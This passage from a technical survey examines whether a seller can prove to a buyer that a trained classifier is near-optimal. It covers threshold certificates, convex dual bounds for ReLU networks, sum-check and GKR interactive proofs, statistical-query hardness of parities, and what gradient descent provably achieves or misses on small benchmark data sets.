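| 0.2 to 0.5 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.12 | 0.36 |

The seller offers the threshold t = 0.2. It is wrong on the weight of 0.02 in the first row and 0.12 in the last, so its loss is 0.14. The seller also sends the certificate a = b = 0.5, which gives region A a weight of 0.02 + 0.10 = 0.12 and region B a weight of 0.12. Every threshold therefore has a loss of at least 0.12, so the seller's loss is within 0.02 of the best possible.

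The buyer can check this by counting. With about 32,000 fresh examples, the buyer can estimate both weights and the seller's loss, all to within one percentage point, with 99% confidence. If the buyer measures 0.12 for each weight and 0.14 for the loss, then L(H) is at least 0.11 and the seller's loss is at most 0.15, so the seller's loss exceeds L(H) by at most 0.04.

The certificate works this well only because the seller's errors lie mostly on one side of the threshold. Suppose instead that the inputs are uniform, the true rule is a threshold at 0.5, and noise flips 14% of the labels at random. The best threshold again has a loss of 0.14, but half its errors lie on each side, and no choice of a and b gives both regions a weight above 0.07. The buyer learns only that the seller's loss is at most twice the best possible. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, for continuously distributed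 inputs, some certificate always shows at least half of L(H). Their protocol therefore has a slack of α = 2.

### Many thresholds and about √d examples

For a single threshold, checking the certificate takes the buyer about as many examples as finding the best threshold without help. The certificate saves examples when each function in the class has d thresholds, one in each of d adjacent intervals. A certificate for this class is a list of d pairs (aᵢ, bᵢ), each with a claimed weight for its two regions, and the claimed weights add up to the lower bound.

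Measuring every region separately would take more than d examples, because with fewer, most regions would receive none. The verifier instead treats the 2d regions and the rest of the data as 2d + 1 cells and tests whether the examples fall into them with the claimed frequencies. The test can use how often two examples land in the same cell, so the number of examples it needs grows only with √d, up to a logarithmic factor. Learning the class takes on the order of d examples, and even estimating L(H) without a prover takes at least about d/log d.

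However, the number of examples the verifier needs also grows with 1/ε⁶, compared with 1/ε² for learning. Ignoring constants, verification at ε = 0.1 therefore uses fewer examples than learning only when d exceeds about 60 billion. Goldwasser and colleagues believe that a better test would reduce 1/ε⁶ to 1/ε². The honest prover needs on the order of d³ examples because it has to state the weights very accurately.

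Mutreja and Shafer remove the factor of 2 for unions of d intervals by replacing the certificate with a summary of the data. The honest prover cuts the line into d/ε pieces of equal weight and sends the share of each label in each piece. The d intervals have at most 2d endpoints, so all but at most 2d pieces lie entirely inside or outside the union. The summary therefore gives the loss of every union to within about 2ε. The verifier tests the summary against its own examples, whose number again grows with √d, and then computes the best union itself. The number of examples also grows as 1/ε^2.5, so at ε = 0.1 the protocol saves examples when d is above about ten.

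### What goes wrong with networks

Neither method extends to networks in an obvious way. A summary of the data would need pieces so small that every network in the class is constant on nearly all of them. Cutting each of 100 inputs into ten ranges gives 10¹⁰⁰ pieces, and a test whose sample size grows with the square root of that number would still need about 10⁵⁰ examples.

A direct analogue of the two regions would be small groups of examples that no network can get entirely right. Each group forces at least one error, so many separate groups would prove a lower bound on the loss. But a network with 1,000 ReLUs can fit any labels on any 1,000 distinct inputs. Every conflicting group must therefore have more than 1,000 examples, so one error per group proves a lower bound of less than 0.1%. The bound is this low even if the labels are coin flips and every network has a loss of 50%. A larger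 group could force more errors, but proving that it does is the original problem again. Thresholds avoid this because two examples, a 1 to the left of a 0, are enough for a conflict.

### Dual solutions of a convex training problem

Convex optimization is another source of lower bounds. Every convex minimization problem has a dual, a maximization problem in which every feasible solution gives a lower bound on the original minimum. In *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers*, Pilanci and Ergen (2020) rewrote the training of two-layer ReLU networks as a convex problem, using squared error with weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. A solution of the dual might therefore certify a lower bound on the training loss.

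The certificate is easiest to explain with a limit on the weights in place of the penalty. Let the network output f(x) = Σ αⱼ·max(0, uⱼ·x), and suppose that the sum of |αⱼ| times the length of uⱼ is at most W. There may be any number of ReLUs. The prover sends one number vᵢ for each of the m training examples. Since (yᵢ − f(xᵢ) − vᵢ)² is never negative, every network in this class has an average squared error of at least

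(1/m)·Σ (2vᵢyᵢ − vᵢ²) − 2Wc,

where c is the largest absolute value that (1/m)·Σ vᵢ·max(0, u·xᵢ) can take for any vector u of length 1. In other words, c measures how well a single ReLU can match the pattern v.

Suppose there are two training examples, x = 1 and x = −1, both with label 1, and W = 1. One ReLU can respond to the first example and another to the second. If the weight is split equally between them, the network outputs 1/2 on both examples, for an average squared error of 0.25. The prover sends v = (1/2, 1/2), the network's shortfall on each example. The first term is 0.75. A single ReLU responds to only one example, so c is 0.25, and the bound is 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25. This equals the network's error, so no network within the weight limit does better, however many ReLUs it has.

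To use this bound, the verifier has to know c, and any value given for c is again a claim about every possible ReLU. Like the algorithm of Arora and colleagues, the verifier can try every possible set of active examples (an activation pattern) and solve a convex problem for each. For 1,000 examples in general position and ReLUs without biases, there are 2,000 patterns when the inputs have two dimensions, about 5 × 10²¹ when they have ten and about 10¹³⁹ when they have a hundred. According to *Adversarial Training of Two-Layer Polynomial and ReLU Activation Networks via Convex Optimization* (2024), the number grows exponentially with the rank of the data (the number of independent directions the inputs span). The method is therefore practical only for inputs that lie in very few dimensions.

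The same paper notes that training works well with a small random subset of the patterns, but the lower bound then covers only networks whose ReLUs follow the sampled patterns, so it can't rule out a better network that uses other patterns. The convex solvers in *Fast Convex Optimization for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2022) also guarantee optimality only over the patterns in the problem they solve. *Convex Relaxations of ReLU Neural Networks Approximate Global Optima in Polynomial Time* (2024) describes exact training algorithms as "often intractable in practice" and cites work that relates two-layer training to MAX-CUT, an NP-hard graph problem.

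The dual bound can also be too low when the class limits the number of ReLUs. With only one ReLU in the example above, the best network fits one point and outputs 0 on the other, for an error of 0.5, but the certificate still gives a lower bound of only 0.25. Pilanci and Ergen's equivalence holds only for networks wide enough to represent the solution of the convex problem. *Global Optimality Beyond Two Layers* (2021) extends the duality to deeper networks, where the constraints range over combinations of activation patterns in different layers. Even a tight bound would apply to squared error, which can be large for a network that classifies every example correctly once its output is thresholded.

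### The sum-check protocol

The coNP barrier applies to certificates that a verifier checks without asking questions, but a verifier that can ask random questions can check any coNP statement in polynomial time. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) explains the usual method, which first turns the statement into a claim about how many assignments satisfy a formula. For the claim that no better network exists, the formula's variables include the bits of the weights, the formula encodes the condition that these weights have a lower loss than the seller's network, and the claimed number of satisfying assignments is zero.

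The sum-check protocol verifies such a count. It first turns the formula into a polynomial g that equals 1 on satisfying assignments and 0 on the others. For instance, "x or y" becomes x + y − xy. The number of satisfying assignments is the sum of g over all assignments of 0 and 1 to the variables. The protocol also evaluates g at other numbers, which have no logical meaning, and does all its arithmetic modulo a prime, here 37.

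Suppose the prover claims that "x or y" has three satisfying assignments.

1. The prover sums over y, leaves x open and sends the polynomial g(x, 0) + g(x, 1) = x + 1. The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1 add up to 3.
2. The verifier picks a random number, say x = 5. The polynomial's value there is 6, so the prover must now show that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 6.
3. The prover sends g(5, y) = 5 − 4y, and the verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1, which are 5 and 1, add up to 6.
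4. The verifier picks y = 9, where this polynomial gives −31, or 6 modulo 37. It evaluates g(5, 9) itself, gets the same result and accepts.

A prover that claimed two satisfying assignments would have to send a polynomial other than x + 1 in the first step. Two different linear polynomials agree at no more than one point, so the false polynomial matches the true one at the verifier's random point with probability at most 1/37. If they differ there, the prover has to defend another false value in the next round, and so on until the verifier evaluates g itself. Real protocols use a much larger prime. For a formula with 100 variables and 300 three-variable clauses, a prime above 2¹⁰⁰ keeps the chance of fooling the verifier below 10⁻²⁷.

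The verifier's work is proportional to the number of variables and clauses, but the honest prover must add up 2⁹⁹ terms for each value of its first polynomial. Czerner and colleagues point out that this prover takes exponential time even in the best case, including on formulas that a good solver would refute at once.

### An honest prover that may search exhaustively

Gur and colleagues use this kind of proof to verify near-optimality for any finite class H and any input distribution. Their verifier needs only on the order of 1/ε labelled examples, but the labels must come from a fixed function that the honest prover can evaluate. For ε = 2% and a failure probability of 1%, the protocol works as follows.

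1. The verifier collects about 2,100 labelled examples and a much larger number of unlabelled inputs, shuffles them and sends the inputs to the prover.
2. The prover labels all of them and names the network with the lowest loss on the resulting sample.
3. The verifier compares the prover's labels with those it already knows and rejects if any differ.
4. The prover shows through an interactive proof that no network in H does noticeably better on the sample.

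If the prover mislabels more than an ε/8 share of the inputs, the verifier almost certainly catches it in the third step. With fewer wrong labels, the measured loss of every network changes by at most ε/8, too little to matter.

The last step is delegated empirical risk minimization. It uses the GKR protocol, named after Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, which proves that a circuit produces a given output. GKR uses sum-check to turn the claim about the output into a claim about the layer of gates below, and repeats this until it reaches the inputs, which the verifier knows. The circuit runs every network in H on every example, counts the errors and compares the lowest count with that of the prover's network. The circuit is enormous, but it is shallow because all the networks run in parallel. The verifier's running time depends mainly on the circuit's depth, so that time is polynomial in the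 logarithm of the number of networks.

The honest prover has to evaluate the whole circuit. A three-neuron network with 100 inputs has 205 weights and thresholds. At 16 bits each, they take up 3,280 bits, so there are 2^3,280, or about 10⁹⁸⁷, possible networks. For circuits of size n^c on n-bit inputs, Gur and colleagues give the prover's running time as n^poly(n).

They say that without double efficiency "the model becomes trivial", because the same protocol then works for every finite class, however hard it is to learn. The number of labelled examples doesn't depend on the class, and the proof uses only the fact that the class's members can be listed. A theory that allowed inefficient provers would not distinguish halfspaces from arbitrary polynomial-size circuits.

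The verifier still needs as many unlabelled inputs as a learner would, and for some classes this is unavoidable. Goldwasser and colleagues constructed a class with VC dimension about d in which every function outputs 1 on exactly half of the possible inputs. If every correct label is 1, a function's loss depends only on how often each input occurs, so labels don't help. A verifier that must output a member of this class needs on the order of d examples, however powerful the prover is.

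### Faster honest provers

An honest sum-check prover doesn't have to add up all the terms one by one. Goenka and Jhanwar's *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #3SAT* (2026) uses the counting algorithms behind the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis to construct a prover that takes 2^O(n/√(log n)) steps, times a polynomial factor, for 3-SAT formulas with n variables and a number of clauses proportional to n.

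A fast counting algorithm isn't enough by itself, because the prover counts only at the start. Once the verifier replaces a variable with a random number, the prover's messages are weighted sums. In the example above, the terms after the first round were 5 and 1. Goenka and Jhanwar observe that each clause still depends on at most three variables, so a small table of integers can describe it. They also observe that the new algorithms work with such tables. After the initial count, the prover runs the algorithm at most n + 3m times, where m is the number of clauses. The verifier's part of the protocol doesn't change.

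The result doesn't yet cover dense formulas. The fast algorithms handle these by first replacing the formula with simpler ones that together have the same number of satisfying assignments. A sum-check prover can't do this, because its messages depend on the formula's polynomial, not only on that number. For example, repeating every clause leaves the satisfying assignments unchanged but squares the polynomial.

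For networks, the obstacle is the number of variables, because the standard translation of a circuit into 3-SAT adds one for every gate. Density is not a problem, since the resulting formula is sparse. A straightforward circuit that runs the 205-weight network on 1,000 examples has at least one gate per weight bit per example, or more than three million. Dividing that number by the square root of its logarithm, which is less than five, leaves an exponent of about 700,000, while exhaustive search has an exponent of 3,280. The new prover is therefore slower for networks than trying every setting of the weights. The underlying algorithms also become useful only at astronomical sizes.

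Another line of work starts from a computation that the prover has to perform anyway and tries to make the proof take little work in comparison. A proof is called doubly efficient here if the prover's time is polynomial in T, the time of the original computation, even when T is huge. The classical proof for a computation that uses S bits of memory can take the prover about 2^(S·log S) steps. For a search through 2^3,280 networks, with just enough memory to hold one network, that is roughly 2^38,000 steps.

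*Towards a Doubly Efficient IP = PSPACE* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives a doubly efficient proof, with a polynomial-time verifier, for every computation that uses polynomial memory and takes at most n^O(log n) steps. The previous limit was n^O(√(log n/log log n)) steps, from *Efficiently Batching Unambiguous Interactive Proofs* (Berger, Goyal and colleagues, 2025).

The new protocol cuts the computation into segments. The prover sends short checksums of the memory contents at the cuts, and both parties apply the protocol again to the segments. If the checksums are far from the true contents, a later test on a small sample exposes the difference. If they are close, the checksums commit the prover to one false history, which must contain a false segment.

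In general, the verifier's time is polynomial in S and 2^√(log T). For a search of 10³⁰ steps, 2^√(log T) is only about 1,000. For the full search through 2^3,280 networks, it is about 10¹⁷, and GKR takes the verifier much less time because that search splits into independent parts. The new protocol could help a seller whose search proceeds in sequence, discarding whole regions of weight settings once it has shown that they contain no better network. But it would only add a proof to the search, not shorten it. The protocol also requires the computation to use polynomial memory. L1 polynomial regression has n^(1/ε²) coefficients, so it exceeds that limit when ε shrinks as n grows.

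### How strong the honest prover must be

Czerner and colleagues state that if a coNP-complete problem had an interactive proof with a polynomial-time honest prover, randomized algorithms could solve every problem in NP in polynomial time. This is because, as with learning, a single program can run both parties and report whether the verifier accepts. A prover for claims about all networks in a class must therefore be strong enough, together with the verifier, to decide whether those claims are true.

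Czerner and colleagues want an honest prover that is not much slower than a good solver. They call a protocol competitive with an algorithm if the prover takes at most a polynomial factor longer on every input. Their protocol is competitive with a version of the Davis-Putnam procedure, an early step towards modern solvers that removes variables from a formula one at a time by combining clauses. It is much faster than listing all assignments but several orders of magnitude slower than current solvers.

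*A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations* (Czerner, Krauss and colleagues, 2026) goes further and handles any refutation in the resolution system. For a formula with n variables, the provers' time is at most proportional to n times the length of the refutation, and the verifier's time is essentially linear in the size of the formula. In tests with up to 250 variables and 1,688 clauses, the verifier was several orders of magnitude faster than a conventional checker, while the provers took about 150 times as long as a standard solver.

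The protocol needs two provers that cannot communicate, and the verifier cannot check that they don't. The paper therefore recommends it for safety, not security. It can catch a faulty solver, but a dishonest seller could run both provers and coordinate their answers. For networks, the computation required also depends on whether a short refutation exists. A formula about a network's loss has to encode a count of errors, and the best-known formulas without short resolution refutations express a fact about counting, that n + 1 pigeons do not fit into n holes.

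These limits concern the hardest formulas, but the cryptographic results give a similar limit for random data, where the best model can be trivial to find but infeasible to prove best. Suppose the inputs are those of Tiegel's distribution-free construction and the labels are coin flips. Every model then has a loss of 50%, so the one that always outputs 0 is optimal, and a prover that knows how the data was generated also knows this. Now suppose an efficient prover could convince an efficient verifier that no model in a class containing all halfspaces does much better. Anyone with examples of unknown origin could then run both programs, giving the verifier these examples and telling the prover that the labels are coin flips.

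If that is true, the verifier accepts a model with 50% loss. If the labels instead follow Tiegel's hidden pattern, some halfspace is almost always right, so a sound verifier must reject or output a model that is much better than guessing. A test on fresh examples would then tell the two cases apart, and the LWE assumption rules out doing so. So under this assumption, a seller can be right that nothing in the class beats guessing, and know why, but have no efficient way to prove it to the buyer.

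## What gradient descent can and cannot give the honest prover

The results so far suggest that training should be hard, yet gradient descent trains large networks successfully every day. According to *Convex Relaxations of ReLU Neural Networks Approximate Global Optima in Polynomial Time*, gradient methods find nearly global minimizers "extremely well" in practice. A seller could build an objection on this:

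1. The hard data are contrived, and real data do not look like them.
2. On real data, gradient descent reaches nearly the lowest loss in the class.
3. So an honest prover that runs gradient descent has a near-optimal network.
4. The network's low measured loss is enough to convince the buyer.

The claim about contrived data is largely right. No hardness result shows that gradient descent fails on a hospital's scans. But a protocol's designer has to specify the distributions on which the honest prover succeeds, and "real data" is too vague for that. The designer would need a definition that includes the scans and excludes the hard cases, and a proof that gradient descent succeeds on every distribution that fits the definition. Requiring natural inputs would not exclude the hard cases, because the hardness result of Diakonikolas and colleagues for halfspaces holds for Gaussian inputs. The seller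 couldn't screen out the hard labels either, since if LWE is hard, no efficient test can distinguish them from coin flips.

Some labels that defeat gradient descent are not even complicated. One example is the parity of a string of bits.

### Learning from averages

Gradient descent uses its training examples only through averages. The statistical query (SQ) model describes what an algorithm can learn this way. An SQ algorithm chooses a function φ(x, y) with values between −1 and 1, and receives a number within τ, the tolerance, of the average of φ over the distribution D. It never sees individual examples, but it can repeat this query many times, choosing each φ based on earlier answers, before it outputs a model.

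A step of gradient descent fits this description. Each entry of the gradient is the average over the data of how fast the loss on an example changes with one weight. A step on a network with p weights makes p queries, so T steps make Tp. In practice, the computer averages over a batch of b examples and rounds the result to precision ρ. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) proves that if bρ² exceeds a constant times log(Tp/δ), an SQ algorithm with tolerance ρ/8 can do as well as the training run, up to an extra loss of δ. Rounding then hides the difference between the batch average and the true average. For a billion weights, a million steps, ρ = 0.008 and δ = 0.01, the condition requires batches of about 600,000 examples, ignoring the constant. Adding random noise to the gradients has a similar effect.

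SQ algorithms cannot learn parities, even without noise in the labels. If the labels are +1 and −1, any query has the form

φ(x, y) = a(x) + g(x)·y.

The average of a(x) is the same for every parity. The average of g(x)·y is the coefficient of g on the secret parity. As in the Goldreich-Levin protocol, the squares of these coefficients sum to at most 1, so at most 1/τ² parities have a coefficient larger than τ. For every other parity, the average of a(x) is a valid answer to the query, and it contains no information about the secret.

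With 100 bits there are about 10³⁰ parities. At a tolerance of 0.001, each query can single out at most a million of them. The 10¹⁵ queries in the training run above therefore single out at most 10²¹ parities, fewer than one in a billion. For all the rest, the run could receive the same answers and end with the same network, but no single network predicts more than a few parities much better than chance.

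This argument does not rely on any unproved conjecture. It also shows that a prover that can use only gradient descent can be worse off than other efficient provers, because Gaussian elimination finds a noiseless parity from slightly more than 100 examples.

Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, point out two weaknesses of SQ bounds. The bounds allow the errors in the answers to be adversarial, whereas in real training they are random. They also show only that every algorithm fails on some parity, which doesn't explain why gradient descent fails on a particular one, such as the parity of all the bits.

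Shoshani and Shamir therefore study a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs, trained by gradient descent from random Gaussian weights, with Gaussian noise added at every step. A network with k + 1 ReLUs can compute the parity of k bits exactly. Training rewards a high average product of the network's output and the correct label, which is 1 for a perfect network. For the parity of 1,000 bits, with 1,001 ReLUs, a step size of 0.01, and a standard deviation of 0.001 for both the noise and the initial weights, their theorem implies that the average product is still below 10⁻²⁴ in absolute value after 200,000 steps, except with probability below 10⁻¹⁸.

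Training fails because the gradient for each ReLU depends on how well a halfspace with the same weights correlates with the parity. For random weights, the mean squared correlation is below 6·exp(−k/4), which is about 10⁻¹⁰⁸ for k = 1,000 bits. The noise swamps a gradient this small, so the weights wander at random.

The theorem covers only this kind of network. Shoshani and Shamir note that gradient descent makes some progress on parities if the neurons have a bump-shaped activation and specially chosen initial weights. A sufficiently contrived network can even carry out Gaussian elimination while it trains.

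### Gradients precise enough to reveal single examples

Abbe and colleagues generalize that last observation. If the precision ρ is finer than 1/(8b), gradient descent on a suitable network can simulate any algorithm that learns from random examples. For batches of 1,000 examples, 13 bits of precision are enough. If the original algorithm runs in polynomial time, the network has polynomial size.

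Suppose φ takes only the values 0 and 1. Its average over 1,000 examples is a whole number of thousandths, so knowing that average with an error of less than half a thousandth is enough to work out exactly how many examples have φ = 1. The procedure counts the examples in a batch that begin with a given string of bits, and lengthens the string bit by bit, drawing a fresh batch each time. Once only one example in a batch matches, the procedure can read off that example's remaining bits. When it has collected enough examples this way, the rest of the network acts as a circuit that runs the learning algorithm on them.

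This network has a special activation function, and its initial weights encode the learning algorithm, so whoever builds it must already have that algorithm. We can infer little about ordinary training from this result, but it means that SQ bounds don't apply to every form of gradient descent.

Cryptographic hardness does apply to every form of gradient descent that takes polynomially many steps on a network of polynomial size, because each is an efficient algorithm. If LWE is as hard as Tiegel assumes, no such form can do noticeably better than guessing on Tiegel's distribution-free data, whatever the architecture, precision or initial weights.

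For halfspaces with Gaussian inputs, the SQ and cryptographic bounds nearly match. Diakonikolas and colleagues cite a proof that an SQ algorithm needs either exponentially many queries or an answer so accurate that estimating it would take about n^(1/ε²) examples. L1 polynomial regression, which an SQ algorithm can carry out, needs about that many examples.

### Where gradient descent provably comes close

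Some theorems bound how far gradient descent on a single neuron ends up from the best possible loss. The loss here is squared error, and L(H) is the lowest loss that any neuron of the given type reaches.

In *Agnostic Learning of a Single Neuron with Gradient Descent*, Frei, Cao and Gu (2020) analyse plain gradient descent from zero weights. If the activation is strictly increasing and never too steep, and the inputs and labels are bounded, the final loss is at most C·L(H) + ε for some constant C. For a ReLU, they prove only a bound of C·√L(H) + ε, and only if the inputs are spread out, meaning that their projection onto any plane has some minimum density near the origin. If the best possible loss is 0.01, the ReLU bound guarantees a loss of only about 0.1, ignoring the constant. They don't know whether the square root reflects a real limit or a weakness of their proof.

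The constant C can also make the guarantee useless. For inputs of length at most 1 and a sigmoid, a smooth activation with outputs between 0 and 1, their formula gives a C of about 164. If the best neuron has a loss of 0.001, the guarantee is that the seller's loss will be at most about 0.164. But a sigmoid with zero weights always outputs 1/2, so with labels between 0 and 1 its loss, which is half the squared error, is at most 0.125. The guaranteed bound is therefore worse than the one the seller has before the first step. Actual runs may do much better than the proof shows.

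Gradient descent achieves full near-optimality, a loss of at most L(H) + ε, if the labels come from a neuron of the given type plus random noise that averages to zero for every input. This guarantee holds for strictly increasing activations on bounded inputs, and for ReLUs on spread-out inputs.

The spread condition matters even without noise. Frei and colleagues cite a construction by Yehudai and Shamir in which a ReLU fits every label, but when gradient descent starts from random weights, its loss stays above a positive constant with high probability. Linear programming would find the ReLU that fits the same data perfectly.

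*Robustly Learning Monotone Generalized Linear Models via Data Augmentation* (Zarifis, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that reaches C·L(H) + ε when the inputs are Gaussian. It works for any activation that is known in advance, never decreases and is never too steep, and C depends on neither the activation nor the number of inputs. The algorithm first finds a rough direction by solving a halfspace problem. It then follows gradients computed on noisy copies of the inputs, reducing the noise as it gets closer.

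| Result | Conditions | Guaranteed loss |
|---|---|---|
| Frei and colleagues | Strictly increasing activation, bounded data | C·L(H) + ε |
| Frei and colleagues | ReLU, bounded and spread-out inputs | C·√L(H) + ε |
| Frei and colleagues | Labels from a neuron plus zero-mean noise | L(H) + ε |
| Zarifis and colleagues | Non-decreasing activation, Gaussian inputs | C·L(H) + ε |

In *Robustly Learning Monotone Single-Index Models*, Wang, Zarifis and colleagues (2025) obtain a constant factor even when the activation is unknown, but they had to replace the usual gradient with a different direction of movement. According to *A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube* (2025), most of these results assume continuous inputs, such as Gaussian inputs. Such results would not cover a hospital's yes-or-no questionnaire. A constant factor without any condition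 on the inputs seems out of reach, since Zarifis and colleagues cite hardness results against it.

Proofs that gradient descent trains a whole network to a global optimum often assume data so simple that no network is needed. *Learning ReLU Networks on Linearly Separable Data* (Wang, 2018) proves that a version of stochastic gradient descent, which uses a small random part of the data at each step, does this for any network with one hidden layer if some hyperplane separates the two labels. A halfspace fits such data perfectly. *Gradient descent provably escapes saddle points* (Cheridito, Jentzen and Rossmannek, 2022) proves convergence to a global minimum from a good enough start when the labels are a linear function of the inputs plus a constant, which ordinary linear regression would find.

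### Training runs that provably fall short

Holzmüller and Steinwart (2020), in *Training Two-Layer ReLU Networks with Gradient Descent is Inconsistent*, describe a large class of data with a single input on which gradient descent, with high probability, finds only a bad local minimum. The network there does little more than linear regression, even if the correct function is curved. They also observed this in numerical experiments, including some with several inputs. These data contain no hidden combinatorial problem or cryptographic key.

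Other theorems cover more networks but prove less. *Non-convergence to the optimal risk for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization* (Do, Jentzen and Riekert, 2025) shows that the common training methods miss the optimal loss with positive probability on every fully connected network with ReLUs or similar neurons, unless the best prediction is a constant. The cause is dead neurons, such as ReLUs that output zero on every input. Their gradient is zero, so their weights never change. If a whole layer is dead, the network gives the same output for every input, and training cannot change that.

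The likelihood of this depends on the network's shape. A ReLU in a later layer receives no negative inputs, so it is dead if all its weights and its bias start out negative. In a layer of two ReLUs that follows another layer of two, both are dead with probability 1/64, and in a network with 300 such layers, at least one layer is entirely dead with probability above 99%. With ten ReLUs per layer, the probability for one layer is about 10⁻³³. Do and colleagues call their conclusion for general networks "rather weak". A prover can also restart from new random weights and keep the best run. This helps when failure is rare, but not on Holzmüller and Steinwart's data, where failure is likely.

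*Non-convergence to global minimizers in data driven supervised deep learning* (2024) proves that, with high probability, gradient descent methods do not converge to a global minimizer for deep ReLU networks. This leaves the prover's problem open, because a network's loss can be within ε of the minimum without reaching it.

### Measured gaps on small problems

Checking whether gradient descent reaches the lowest loss on real data requires knowing what that loss is. *Global Optimality Beyond Two Layers* compares stochastic gradient descent with a convex reformulation of the same training problem on six small public data sets. The model is a sum of ten three-layer ReLU networks, trained to minimize squared error plus a penalty on large weights.

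| Data set | Examples | Inputs | Objective, gradient descent | Objective, convex | Test error, gradient descent | Test error, convex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acute inflammation | 120 | 6 | 0.0029 | 0.0013 | 0.0224 | 0.0217 |
| Acute nephritis | 120 | 6 | 0.0039 | 0.0021 | 0.0198 | 0.0192 |
| Balloons | 16 | 4 | 0.7901 | 0.6695 | 0.2693 | 0.1496 |
| Breast tissue | 106 | 9 | 0.5219 | 0.3979 | 1.4082 | 1.0377 |
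| Fertility | 100 | 9 | 0.1250 | 0.1224 | 0.3551 | 0.5050 |
| Pittsburgh bridges | 92 | 7 | 0.1723 | 0.1668 | 1.4373 | 1.3112 |

Gradient descent never reached the lower value. If ε is 0.01 on the scale of the objective, its result would count as near-optimal on four of the data sets and miss by about 0.12 on the other two. On the fertility data, the network with the higher training objective had the lower test error, so a lower training objective does not necessarily mean a lower true loss.

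The true gaps may be smaller or larger than these. The convex problem can add up any number of networks, while gradient descent had ten, so some of the difference may come from size. But the exact convex problem for the breast tissue data could involve about 6 × 10¹¹ activation patterns in the first layer alone. The experiment presumably used a random subset, as the paper suggests for large cases, so the true minimum could be lower.

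In an experiment on five artificial examples with two inputs, runs of gradient descent tended to get stuck in local minima when the model added up only a few networks. When it added up more networks, all five runs reached the global minimum.

Classifiers have another source of error, because gradient descent cannot minimize the number of mistakes directly. A small change in the weights usually changes no label, so the gradient is zero wherever it exists. Training instead minimizes a smooth substitute, such as the logistic loss, which can have a very different minimum. Take nine examples at x = 1 with label +1, one at x = 20 with label −1, and classifiers that output the sign of w·x. A positive w makes one mistake and a negative w makes nine. But at w = 0, the distant example contributes 10 to the derivative of the total logistic loss, while the other nine together contribute −4.5. The derivative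 is therefore positive, and since the loss is convex, its minimum is at a negative w. Gradient descent easily finds that minimum, but the resulting classifier mislabels 90% of the examples, when 10% was possible.

*An efficient, provably optimal algorithm for the 0-1 loss linear classification problem* (He and Little, 2023) gives an algorithm that finds a halfspace with the fewest possible mistakes on the training data. On most of the small real data sets tested, it also has higher test accuracy than the standard approximate methods. It takes about N^(D+1) steps for N examples with D inputs each. With 150 examples and three inputs, it needs at most 1.2 seconds, but with ten inputs it would take about 65 million years at the same speed.

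In *Deep-ICE*, He, Miao and Little (2025) extend the method to two-layer networks with K hidden neurons. Their algorithm takes about N^(DK+1) steps, and one problem with 122 billion configurations took minutes on a graphics processor. For larger data sets, they first shrink the data with a heuristic, so the result is no longer guaranteed to be optimal. They report that this version still has significantly higher training accuracy than gradient descent on the same kind of model.

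These experiments refute the claim that gradient descent always comes within a small ε of the minimum, but only for models far smaller than commercial ones. For larger networks the exact minimum is unknown, but finding a better solution than gradient descent's shows that gradient descent missed it. *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape* (Yu, 2026) reports that quasi-Newton methods, which also use estimates of the loss's curvature, reach deeper minima of the training loss than stochastic gradient descent when allowed to fit the training data extensively.

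### Zero training error

Very large networks often reach zero training error. Anyone can confirm this by running the network on the sample, and it proves that the prover has found the minimum on that sample, since the error can't go below zero. But the buyer needs a lower bound on L(H), the lowest loss on the distribution rather than the sample.

The minimum loss on a random sample does give a lower bound on L(H). The best network in the class has a true loss of L(H), so its loss on the sample is close to L(H), and the minimum can't be higher than this network's sample loss. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 23,000 examples keep the sampling error below one percentage point with 99% confidence, however large the class is. If a seller could prove that every network in the class errs on at least 14% of such a sample, the buyer would know that L(H) is at least 13%. Zero training error only gives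 a lower bound of −1%, which is uninformative because an error rate can't be negative.

Suppose a seller's very wide network has memorized the labels of 100,000 random 1,000-bit strings but mislabels half of all new strings. If the labels are coin flips, no network can do better. If the labels are the parity of all the bits, a network with 1,001 ReLUs makes no errors, while the seller's does no better than guessing. The training error is zero and the test error is 50% in both cases, so these error rates don't show whether the network is near-optimal.

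Zero training error is stronger evidence of low true loss when the class is small compared with the sample. He and Little quote a standard bound for halfspaces. With 100 inputs and a million examples, it limits the true loss to about 3 percentage points above the training loss, ignoring constants. If the training error is zero, the true loss is at most about 3%, and so is its distance from L(H). Bounds of this kind guarantee nothing once the VC dimension exceeds the number of examples. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, notes that they can be numerically loose for networks that fit their training data exactly.

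Gradient descent has an advantage over an arbitrary method that reaches zero training error. Abbe and colleagues point out that a class with many more weights than examples typically contains many networks with zero training error, most of which would do very badly on new data. Gradient descent tends to settle on particular networks among these, which may be much better. That helps explain why large networks work so well in practice, and it can give the buyer a good network. But a test error of 3% reached this way still measures only L(h).

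### Having, knowing and showing

An honest prover can lack a near-optimal network, the knowledge that its network is near-optimal, or a way to show this to the buyer. If the loss is below ε, the buyer's test on fresh examples shows both of them that the network is near-optimal. At any higher loss, the prover can have a near-optimal network without knowing it, or know it without being able to show the buyer.

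A seller whose classifier gets 15% of fresh scans wrong may have the best network in the class without knowing it. More runs that also end near 15% would not settle the question, because they are evidence of where gradient descent ends up, which may not be near the best network. On the parity of 1,000 bits, a seller using ordinary gradient descent would not find a good network, because every run would end near 50% error even though a perfect network exists. On Holzmüller and Steinwart's data, most runs would end at similarly poor networks.

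A prover needs information beyond the measured loss to know that its network is near-optimal. For example, a seller may know that the labels in its data come from a single neuron plus zero-mean noise, because it built the device that produced them. The seller can then conclude from the theorem of Frei and colleagues that gradient descent has found a near-optimal neuron. A buyer who has only examples cannot rely on that theorem without first establishing where the labels came from.

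## Weaker claims that an honest prover can afford to prove

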